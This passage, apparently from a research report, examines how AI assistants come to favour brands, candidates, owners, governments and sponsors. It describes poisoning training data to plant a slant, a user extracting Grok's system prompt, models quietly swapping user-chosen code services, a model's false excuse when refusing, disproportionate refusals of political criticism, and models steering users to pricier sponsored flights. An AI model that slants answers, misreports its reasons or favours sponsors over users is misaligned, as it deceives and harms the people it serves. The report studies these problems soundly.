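where $K$ is 1 for any kettle maker and 0 for anything else, and $O$ is 1 only for a name that the model recognizes as Orvane. Training adjusts $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. If every example is about Orvane and calls for praise of 1, training needs only $a+b=1$. Raising both numbers at the same rate gives $a=b=0.5$, so a rival that appeared in none of the examples receives half of the praise. Now add examples in which the model answers questions about rivals as it did before. These require $a=0$, which leaves $b=1$. Orvane keeps all of its praise and the rivals receive none.

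Unrelated examples can't do this, because they contain no information about $a$. Yan and colleagues suggest adding unbiased examples about related topics for the same reason, but did not test this. Their poisoned model's slant spread very little even without these examples. The unpoisoned part of its training data may have limited the spread, or the model may already have represented famous names like Biden and Harris distinctly enough.

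Counterexamples can also remove spread that the editor wants. If the model hasn't learned that ORVN is Orvane's ticker and represents it only as the stock of some kettle company, then $K$ is 1 and $O$ is 0. The ticker received half of the praise before the counterexamples and receives none after them. An editor who wants the slant to cover a little-known alias would have to train on that alias as well.

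## What audits find about brands and public figures

Researchers deliberately created the slants described so far. Finished assistants also favour some names over others, usually with no evidence that anyone intended it. Most audits of this favouritism count how often an assistant recommends a name, but those counts can reflect the quality of what is recommended as well as slant.

### Brands in shopping answers

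*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), an early audit, tested how models match brands with positive or negative attributes. The models linked negative attributes to local brands more than to global ones. On a scale where 0 means no association, GPT-4o scored 0.39 when the test ran in one direction between brand and attribute, and 0.57 in the other. Gemma-7B scored below 0.07 in both directions, and one of those results could easily be chance (p = 0.15), although the paper reports it as significant. The bias tended to grow when the researchers replaced the brand names with the phrases "global brand" and "local brand", so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation.

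*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) put 80 Italian shopping questions to three newer systems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with web search on and off, and collected 19,200 answers. It measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google. Brands in the least popular fifth each appeared in under 1% of answers on average, compared with 1.2 to 5.3% for those in the most popular fifth, depending on the system. The link between popularity and appearances weakened when the question came with a short description of a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, perhaps because the model then had to match brands to a budget instead of listing the best-known ones.

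Popular brands may be popular because they are good, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. Four models ranked five product pages for each of 24 questions, and the researchers changed the names on one page but kept its facts the same. That page's average rank worsened from 3.21 with its real names to 3.65 with an invented brand and product name.

Being recognized seems to have mattered more than being famous. When the page carried a rival's brand and an invented product name, a better-known rival did only 0.05 places better than a lesser-known one, which could be chance. But even the lesser-known rival did 0.19 places better than an invented brand. Rewriting the page in a more persuasive style, without adding facts, gained only 0.02 places. (The disguise was imperfect. With all names removed, the models could still guess the original brand 38% of the time, although the guessing had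 no visible relation to the size of the effect.)

These effects are much smaller than in Chu and Hou's experiment, where real skincare brands won every time. The products there differed only in name, whereas full pages from five companies give a model other reasons to choose. Orvane would be at the greatest disadvantage when a shopper asks about kettles with the same listed features.

Models also don't always pick popular brands as their final choice. In Parikh's study, the brand that a model named first when asked for any brand appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists, but the model picked it only 31% of the time. An audit that counts mentions will therefore find market leaders ahead, while an audit of the same assistant that counts final picks may find Firefox ahead of Chrome, and both can be accurate.

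*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that three assistants kept the same favourites across user groups and wordings, with rank correlations above 0.95 for laptops. This meets the consistency part of the definition of a slant, but not the part about facts.

Monaco and colleagues included only brands that at least one system had mentioned five times or more, so they could not detect a company that the models never mention. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) avoids this by listing competitors independently of the model. If Orvane is on that list but never appears in an answer, the auditor can record zero mentions.

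### Providers in generated code

A model that writes software also chooses whose services the software will use, and the user may not notice that it has made a choice. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 programming requests covering 30 kinds of task, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. They measured how unevenly each model used the available providers with the Gini index:

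$$G=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,p_i-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of providers and $p_i$ is provider $i$'s share of all uses, with providers ordered from least to most used. The value is 0 when all providers are used equally, and 0.9 when only one of ten is used. The median across models and tasks was 0.80. In speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's service.

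Models may use some services more than others because they are better or more convenient, so the researchers compared the results with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%. Amazon's services appeared in over 30% of the models' cloud-hosting code, and Azure in only 2%. The requests in this part of the study asked for open-source services, so the comparison with the cloud market is imperfect, but that should have affected Amazon as well as Microsoft.

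The models replaced a service the user had already chosen in 11,582 of 571,057 answers (2%), mostly when the user had asked them to fix code or translate it into another programming language. They most often switched to Google's services and most often removed Microsoft's. In a small test, 87% of participants didn't notice the change.

The team tested two instructions on a smaller set of requests, chosen to include many replacements. Telling the models to answer fairly and objectively raised the replacement rate in all seven, while telling them to keep the named service lowered it by an average of 19.9 percentage points. These models are now several generations old, and current coding assistants may behave differently.

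### Candidates in the 2026 midterms

Elbouanani and colleagues found that models can label the same sentence differently when only the politician's name changes. In an election, a more practical question is whether an assistant will tell people to vote for one candidate.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races for Congress and governor. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models recommended the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

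Convovo queried the models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build a model into their own products, and told them to give one name without hedging. When the researchers put the same direct question to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both declined to recommend anyone. A company's own app can include instructions and checks that an outside developer's product lacks. Before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, according to *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026).

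OpenAI objected that the API test doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to read 97% as the share of ChatGPT users who hear an endorsement of a Democrat, but it is a weaker defence of the model, because a business could build a voting guide on the API. Parikh also said that the apps gave largely matching recommendations after simple changes to the prompt, and that the same leanings could affect conversations about which issues matter.

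The API didn't give access to the bare model either. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Those tokens may have been harmless technical text, or they may have been instructions that affected the answers.

An audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives a better picture of ordinary use. For *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), 160 people in five states with close Senate races sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. About a week after the election, 167 people asked whom they should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), mostly Democrats.

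Half of those 34 recommendations came with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched off, so knowledge of the user's politics doesn't explain them. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT became less restrained because the election had ended or because the question was in the past tense. They also asked it news questions, and two judging models rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The average was −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after. This suggests a steady lean toward the Democratic side, though the news itself may have been less flattering to one party. The results are preliminary.

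These results don't establish a slant toward a particular candidate, because a model that picks Democrats in 97% of answers about hundreds of different races is probably responding mainly to party. Grok departed from the pattern when a Republican faced a serious controversy, such as sexual harassment allegations, so it took some account of the individuals. An auditor looking for a slant for or against one candidate would have to compare her with similar members of her own party. Auditors can also study party alone by removing the candidates, as Miyazaki and Hall did with 36,300 queries about the part of Japan's ballot on which people vote for a party instead of a person.

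### Telling the causes apart

Grok and GPT-6.1 Sol seem to have relied on different sources for their recommendations. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. GPT-6.1 Sol often used Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

Parikh then turned off search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in its weights, while Grok's result depends on its search terms and sources.

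The test supports the conclusion about GPT better than the one about Grok. A refusal hides a model's preference, so Grok's 27 refusals don't show that its weights are neutral. Grok also wrote its own search terms, and it searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion, and sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican. These choices come from the model or from hidden instructions, so a political lean that disappears when search is turned off may still have come from the model.

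Search may still contribute to a lean that survives without it. In the Italian brand audit, a tenfold rise in popularity was associated with 0.87 extra mentions per hundred answers with search off and 0.89 with it on, so the weights can evidently produce the whole effect. But popular brands also fill the web, which can produce the same lean, and 95.5% of the brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned after searching appeared in at least one page it had found. The weights and the search results can also reinforce each other. In travel, 45% of the mentions of the most popular brands were of names GPT had already included in its first search, before reading any page, compared with 7% for the least popular.

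Giving models the same pages is a sharper test than removing the pages. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) uses a fixed pool of ten search results for each of several election questions, drawn mostly from articles that real systems had cited. If Grok and GPT-6.1 Sol still recommended opposite parties when given the same ten pages, differences in their search results could not be the reason. An auditor could also give each model the pages that the other had retrieved and see how many recommendations changed.

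Other causes need other comparisons:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The name is common in training text | Compare it with equally famous names | Its advantage shrinks or disappears |
| Training text praises or criticizes it | Have the pretrained model continue neutral sentences about it and its rivals | The difference in tone is already there |
| Preference training | Compare copies of the model from before and after that stage | The difference appears or grows between them |
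| Search results | Supply the same fixed pages, then exchange them | The recommendation changes with the pages |
| Hidden instructions | Compare the app with the API, or run a downloaded copy without a system prompt | The difference depends on how the auditor reaches the model |

More than one test may give a positive result. Common names have an advantage, but preference training can counteract it. In the three open models that Parikh followed through training, preference training tended to give the largest boost to brands that were less obvious choices for the pretrained model. Azure's near absence from generated code also suggests that something besides market presence matters, although market share is only a rough guide to how often a service appears in training text.

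Outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1 Sol before and after preference training, because only OpenAI has both versions. The result with search off suggests that the model itself has a lean, but it can't show which stage of training produced it or fully rule out instructions that the researchers couldn't see.

### Whether someone made it happen

Even if Grok favours Republicans, several other things must be true before we can conclude that someone made it do so. The inference is tempting because Elon Musk, who controls the company behind Grok, gave more than $445 million to political groups in the 2026 election cycle, mostly to support Republicans, according to Bloomberg figures that IBTimes UK cites.

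The lean has to appear in more than one kind of question. Grok's 92% comes from a forced choice, which may exaggerate a slight preference. There must also be no factual explanation for the lean. This is hard to establish for candidates, because people disagree about which facts should decide a vote, and it is only somewhat easier for products such as kettles.

A lean in a model's answers is evidence of steering by the developer only if it comes from something the developer controls. If Grok recommends Republicans because conservative voter guides rank highly in its searches, the people who wrote and promoted those guides may have had more influence than anyone at xAI. If xAI chose the search terms or gave those sites priority, there is more reason to suspect the company. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

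A model's preference for a brand is evidence of deliberate steering only if ordinary training is also an unlikely explanation. The brand audits show that ordinary training can produce such preferences by itself. Parikh found that models from every major laboratory favored many of the same brands when asked to pick one. Brooks, one of those brands, is very unlikely to have arranged this with all of the laboratories.

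Finally, someone must have intended the result, and a motive is poor evidence of intent. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (November 2025) reported that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia and a yes vote on a Democratic redistricting measure in California. These are anecdotes from a partisan outlet about an earlier version. Still, Musk controlled Grok then too, so his preferences don't reliably predict its answers. Someone may also have changed Grok during the following year because they disliked those answers.

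A calculation shows how little favouritism alone can prove. Let $I$ mean that someone installed a slant toward a brand, and $F$ that the model favours it. Then

$$\frac{P(I\mid F)}{P(\text{not }I\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid I)}{P(F\mid \text{not }I)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not }I)}$$

Suppose an assistant ranks Orvane first among ten similar kettle makers. Suppose also that an installed slant toward Orvane would produce this ranking 95% of the time, and that without a slant each maker has a 10% chance of coming first. The ranking then raises the odds that someone installed a slant toward Orvane 9.5-fold. If the probability was one in 1,000 before the test, it is now just under 1%. If all ten makers started at one in 1,000, there was already about a 1% chance that someone had installed a slant toward one of them, and the test mostly shifts that probability to Orvane.

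Better evidence would be a change that ordinary training rarely produces. For example, Orvane might rank level with its rivals in the previous version of the model and well ahead in the new one, while the rivals' scores barely moved and the kettles stayed the same. If a slant that narrow appeared with search off, it would be hard to explain by fame or a general preference for certain brands. It could still be an accident of training. To show intent, the auditor would need a record of someone's decision, such as training examples written to praise Orvane, an instruction in the system prompt, an internal message or a contract. A developer might also notice an accidental slant and choose to keep it, and an auditor couldn't detect that choice from the model's answers.

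## Chatbots that favour their developers, owners and home governments

In February 2025, users of the social network X found that the system prompt of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This is one of the few public records of someone deciding to tilt a model's answers about a named person.

### Grok and Elon Musk

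According to eWeek, one user exposed the line by asking Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and telling it to print the instructions behind its answer. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He told people that a former OpenAI employee had added it without asking anyone, that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved, Fortune (2025) reports.

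This slant was in the system prompt and worked through retrieval. Grok could still search the web, but it had to discard pages that made one kind of accusation against Musk or Trump. The rule would be slanted even if every discarded page was wrong, because it did not cover similar accusations against anyone else. The weights seem to have had the opposite slant, since Grok 3 had made some harsh remarks about Musk and Trump in the week after its release.

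A written instruction is good evidence that its author wanted the effect, but it doesn't show whether anyone else did. The public has only xAI's account of that.

In July 2025 xAI changed the prompt again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new version included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. This could lead Grok to discount critical coverage of Musk, but it would also apply to anyone else the press criticizes, so it is weak evidence of favour toward the owner.

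Within days, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. The computer scientist Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before it replied. The Decoder (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and US immigration, but found no official instruction telling Grok to follow Musk's views.

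xAI treated the behaviour as a fault. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI adjusted the prompt, and a developer's comment there said that a fix to the underlying model was on its way.

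On that account, Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's views came from its weights, while the opinions came from the search results. Its answers could therefore change whenever Musk posted something new. For example, if Musk attacked a politician in the morning, a user who asked about her that afternoon might get a less favourable answer.

No published evidence shows that anyone trained Grok to do this. The visible searches are a modest reason to believe xAI, because a developer who wanted Grok to share Musk's opinions could have trained them directly into the model, leaving no searches for users to see.

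### Assistants and the companies that make them

If xAI's explanation is right, any model that has learned who made it could drift toward its maker's views or products without anyone asking for it. Everything-PR's *Every Major AI Assistant Favors Its Parent Company* (2026) presents figures on products from 5W, a public relations agency that calls itself "the AI Communications Firm" and stands to gain if companies worry about how assistants describe them.

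5W put 32,200 prompts about the AI industry to five assistants in two rounds between January and May 2026. Its main measure is a ratio:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{rate at which an assistant recommends its own maker}}{\text{rate at which the other assistants recommend that maker}}$$

The lift was 2.0 for ChatGPT, 1.7 for Gemini, 1.6 for Google's AI Overviews and 1.2 for Claude. Perplexity's was 2.4, but only for questions about search tools.

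The ratio does correct for the quality of a company's products. If OpenAI makes good models, every assistant should recommend it often, and the lift should stay near 1. In the study of generated code by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, even DeepSeek's model nearly always chose Google for speech recognition, so a Gemini model that did the same would not be favouring its maker.

But the results don't fully support the headline. 5W accepted differences of up to 0.4 between its two rounds, so Claude's lift of 1.2 may not be real, and the gap between Claude and AI Overviews is within that tolerance. A lift of 2.0 could also mean that the other assistants recommend OpenAI too rarely. Even a real lift might have nothing to do with a developer's wishes, because ChatGPT may have learned more about OpenAI's products or may retrieve OpenAI's pages more often.

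An auditor could separate some of these causes by turning search off and changing only what the system prompt says about the model's identity. If the same model recommends OpenAI when the prompt says OpenAI made it, and Google when the prompt says Google did, it favours whichever company is named as its maker. If it recommends OpenAI either way, the preference more likely comes from what it learned about the products. The same test would work for comparing the companies' chief executives. 5W's benchmark can't distinguish a slant in the weights from one in a hidden prompt or in the search results, and it gives no evidence of intent.

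### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

Tests of favour toward governments have a firmer basis. The broadest is *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Ghent University. In November and December 2024, the team questioned 19 models in up to six languages about 3,991 politically relevant people, selected from a database built on Wikipedia.

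The researchers first asked a model to describe a person, such as the whistleblower Edward Snowden, without hinting that they were interested in its attitude. They then gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They converted these ratings to numbers from 0 to 1. They also compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to catch cases in which the model had confused two people or had too little information.

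The largest difference was between American models questioned in English and Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The people the Chinese models favoured were mostly Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similar to Grok, so its position is hard to attribute to Musk. In China, Baidu's model was comparatively supportive of China and Russia, while Alibaba's was comparatively supportive of the United States and Europe. The researchers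 suggest that Baidu was targeting the domestic market and Alibaba was targeting an international one.

Because every model described the same people, differences in those people's records can't explain the contrasts. But a contrast between two models doesn't show which one is slanted. The American models may describe the activists too favourably, or the Chinese models too unfavourably. Buyl and colleagues deliberately avoid this question because they doubt that a neutral position exists. They also don't try to identify what causes the contrasts.

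The second scoring step is a weakness because each model scored its own text. A high score may mean that the model wrote a warm description or that it rated a bland one as warm. Having one outside judge score all the descriptions would have separated these two explanations, but the scores would then have reflected that judge's biases. The models are also now several generations old.

### What Chinese and Russian models leave out

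Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), most of whom also worked on the Ghent study, looked for censorship in how 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models answered questions about political figures. They counted refusals and error messages as hard censorship, and the omission or downplaying of key facts as soft censorship. Both occurred in all three groups of models, but mostly in ways suited to the provider's home audience.

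There is less published evidence on Russian models than on Chinese ones. Buyl and colleagues included models from three Russian developers, and found that models questioned in Russian tended to be critical of the West. But that finding covers every model that supports Russian, including American ones, so it concerns the language more than the developers.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Many of the questions came from lists of events and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government is known to have censored. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations and counted refusals, short answers, and answers that missed every key fact.

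When questioned in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers also missed every key fact about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. (BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no worse than the American models on this measure, at about 8%.)

Some wrong answers rejected the question's premise. One Chinese model replied that no official information in China described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Other answers avoided the point, such as a reply to a question about internet censorship that said the government manages the internet lawfully. In another answer, a model invented a biography for Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, describing him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

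Refusals are an indirect measure of slant. A model that declines to discuss a dissident hasn't criticized him, but the government that imprisoned him benefits when the model won't explain why. The test covers topics and events as well as names, and it doesn't include equally sensitive questions about another country for comparison.

Some of the censorship happens outside the weights. In manual tests, Pan and Xu saw services end and delete whole conversations, which a separate filter or the operator must have done. Their main results cover only single answers obtained through developer interfaces, so people using a Chinese chatbot's own app may encounter more censorship than they measured.

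### Leaders whom American models won't criticize

Models also protect governments that had no part in making them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, including Meta's, in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It compared five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

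The Board wrote seven requests and repeated each one five times for four targets in every place: a named person, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. After technical failures it had 13,524 answers. Two of the requests asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences:

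| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles III all five times it was asked. It never wrote one against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it did not produce such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro responded to the Board that it couldn't violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour.

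These models protect restrictive governments, but their answers do not appear to show approval of them. Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive one, and usually gave human rights as the reason. The models were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, but they mostly cited the danger to the protester.

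Averaging sentiment over the answered opinion questions would therefore suggest a slant against these governments, but counting refused flyers suggests one in their favour, so an auditor needs both measures.

The slant was probably in the weights. The Board supplied its own short system prompt, turned off the cloud providers' additional filters, and sent every request from a country whose laws were not part of the test. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and the Board reached both DeepSeek models through an American cloud provider, so a filter on DeepSeek's own app can't explain their refusals.

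Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Local law is a poor explanation, because criticizing Taiwan's president is legal there. Perhaps the model had learned to be careful with anything involving China, but the Board could not determine a cause for this or any other difference. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) mentions two possibilities the Board raised: biases in the training data, and companies weighing their risks and liabilities.

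### Training text, law and deliberate choice

A model may favour a government because of the text it learned from, because a law constrained its developer, or because the developer wanted the result. The contrast between Chinese and American models mixes these, since Buyl and colleagues changed the developer and the language together. Let $s_{CC}$ be the average score that Chinese models questioned in Chinese give a set of Chinese leaders, $s_{UE}$ the score from American models questioned in English, and $s_{UC}$ the score from American models questioned in Chinese. Then

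$$s_{CC}-s_{UE}=(s_{CC}-s_{UC})+(s_{UC}-s_{UE})$$

The first bracket changes the developer and keeps the language fixed. The second changes the language and keeps the developers fixed.

Nearly all of the gap in refusals is in the first bracket. DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese and GPT-4o refused none, so switching GPT-4o to English could hardly lower its rate. Across the models, refusals were more common in Chinese, but refusal rates differed much less between languages than between developers.

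The language of a question can affect how favourable a chatbot's answer is. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues had nine people compare commercial models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. For example, when asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition.

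Waight and colleagues found that state media could plausibly influence these answers through training data. In a large public training dataset, 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, so they had probably trained on it.

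The researchers then trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 further on state-coordinated text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The effect partly carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. This comes closest to testing whether a trained slant crosses languages, although it concerns a whole government instead of one name. The added text also came at the end of training, so no later text could dilute its effect.

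The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, lower media freedom correlated with models answering more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. When the team repeated its audits on current models, all of them still favoured China's government more in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages. Its answers in English suggest that something about the developer also matters, but Chinese training text could still be the cause, because the Llama experiment showed that such text can also affect answers in English.

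Legal pressure is the best explanation for the refusals. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that harms the nation's image or incites separatism. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu report that the regulator audits how models answer politically sensitive questions and has said publicly that it made companies change their products. For example, BaiChuan stopped using certain data sources, and the company 360 improved its blocking of sensitive content.

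Two of Pan and Xu's comparisons fit this explanation. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the rules took effect, also refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But it is only one model, and it has academic origins, so its developers may have been less restrictive anyway.

The comparison by sensitivity can't fully separate the effects of the law from those of the training text. Decades of censorship have removed the same sensitive subjects from the Chinese web, so a model trained on it would contain less information about them even if the law didn't constrain its developer. Missing text could explain why a model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, but it doesn't explain a stock refusal well, which looks more like a result of training or a filter.

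| Explanation | Result that would support it | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the training text | The same model answers differently when the language changes | Answers were often more favourable in Chinese; refusals rose less |
| Legal pressure | Refusals cluster on the subjects the law covers and increase after it takes effect | They cluster there, but the evidence of an increase depends on one early model |
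| A developer's own choice | Companies under the same law produce different models | Baidu's and Alibaba's models described political figures differently |

China's published rules and the regulator's statements show that the government intends to restrict what models say, but they don't show what any developer did to its weights. So Pan and Xu describe their study as observational and don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. For DeepSeek, deliberate training is a reasonable inference from the law and the results, but nobody has published the training examples or an internal order.

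State media can influence chatbots even when no government intends it to. Governments controlled newspapers long before chatbots existed, and Waight and colleagues expect governments to try to change what chatbots say but found no evidence that any had done so. China's rules give developers a clear reason to suppress answers about dissidents, but do not obviously require favourable descriptions of Soviet or North Korean leaders. The Chinese models' favourable descriptions of those leaders may come solely from their training text.

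## Advertising and the incentive to favour sponsors

A company that wants an assistant to speak well of it can pay the developer instead of publishing text and hoping that a developer trains on it. If Orvane pays the firm behind a chatbot, a labelled advertisement for its kettles might appear beside an answer, or the answer might include an Orvane kettle marked as sponsored. The chatbot might also describe Orvane more favourably than it otherwise would, without telling the shopper about the payment.

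An answer is slanted if it has been made more favourable to Orvane without disclosure. A labelled advertisement isn't a slant, because it doesn't change what the model itself says about Orvane. A sponsored item inside an answer is harder to classify, because the label may apply to the product's place on the list but not to the favourable sentences around it.

### What assistants sell today

ChatGPT's advertisements are separate from its answers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to put labelled ads below the answer (MediaPost, *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*). Tests began on 9 February with adults in the US on the Free and Go plans (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages. By 21 October, the ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI,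 *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

OpenAI lists "answer independence" among its advertising principles, the principle that ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

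This rules out selling the answer, but a weaker incentive to favour advertisers remains. Most ChatGPT campaigns bid for clicks or other outcomes, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. Few people will click on an Orvane ad below an answer saying that the lids crack, so a developer could earn more by softening its model's criticism of advertisers, even if none of them asked. There seems to be no published evidence that OpenAI has done this.

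The ads are also moving closer to the conversation. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* reports that in November 2026 ChatGPT began showing a labelled ad while users wait for it to generate an image. OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers in September, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). An agent that speaks for Orvane would presumably praise it, so a shopper would need to know throughout the conversation whose agent it was. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach users.

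Other companies started earlier. Microsoft had put ads into Bing Chat by March 2023, according to a news report cited in *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024). Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and had added eleven countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

Travel sites earn commissions on what their assistants recommend. *TourMart* (2026) describes how they manage this conflict of interest today. They attach a short disclosure to each message, write internal rules such as one against mentioning higher-commission offers first, and test which messages lead to more bookings. Outsiders can't inspect the rules. The booking tests can't detect steering, because they count a sale the same way whether the assistant found the traveller a better hotel or a worse one with a higher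 commission.

### A test with sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when an operator's interests conflict with a user's. Their framework draws on advertising regulation and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs. A sponsored model can break these norms in several ways. The team measured whether models would:

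- recommend a more expensive sponsored product
- bring up a sponsored product when the user had chosen another
- describe the sponsored product more favourably
- leave out its price
- leave out the sponsorship
- promote a service that the user didn't need
- promote a service likely to harm the user

In the main test, the model was the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and encouraged it to favour them. A customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. The sponsors changed at random, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain the results.

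Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored one. In further tests, the model could recommend sponsored tutoring services to a user who wanted help with a mathematics problem, or sponsored payday lenders to a user who was short of money. The ranges in the table cover results for richer and poorer customers, with and without step-by-step reasoning by the model.

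| Result | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Brought it up unasked | 100% | 81–94% | 66–93% | 56–90% |
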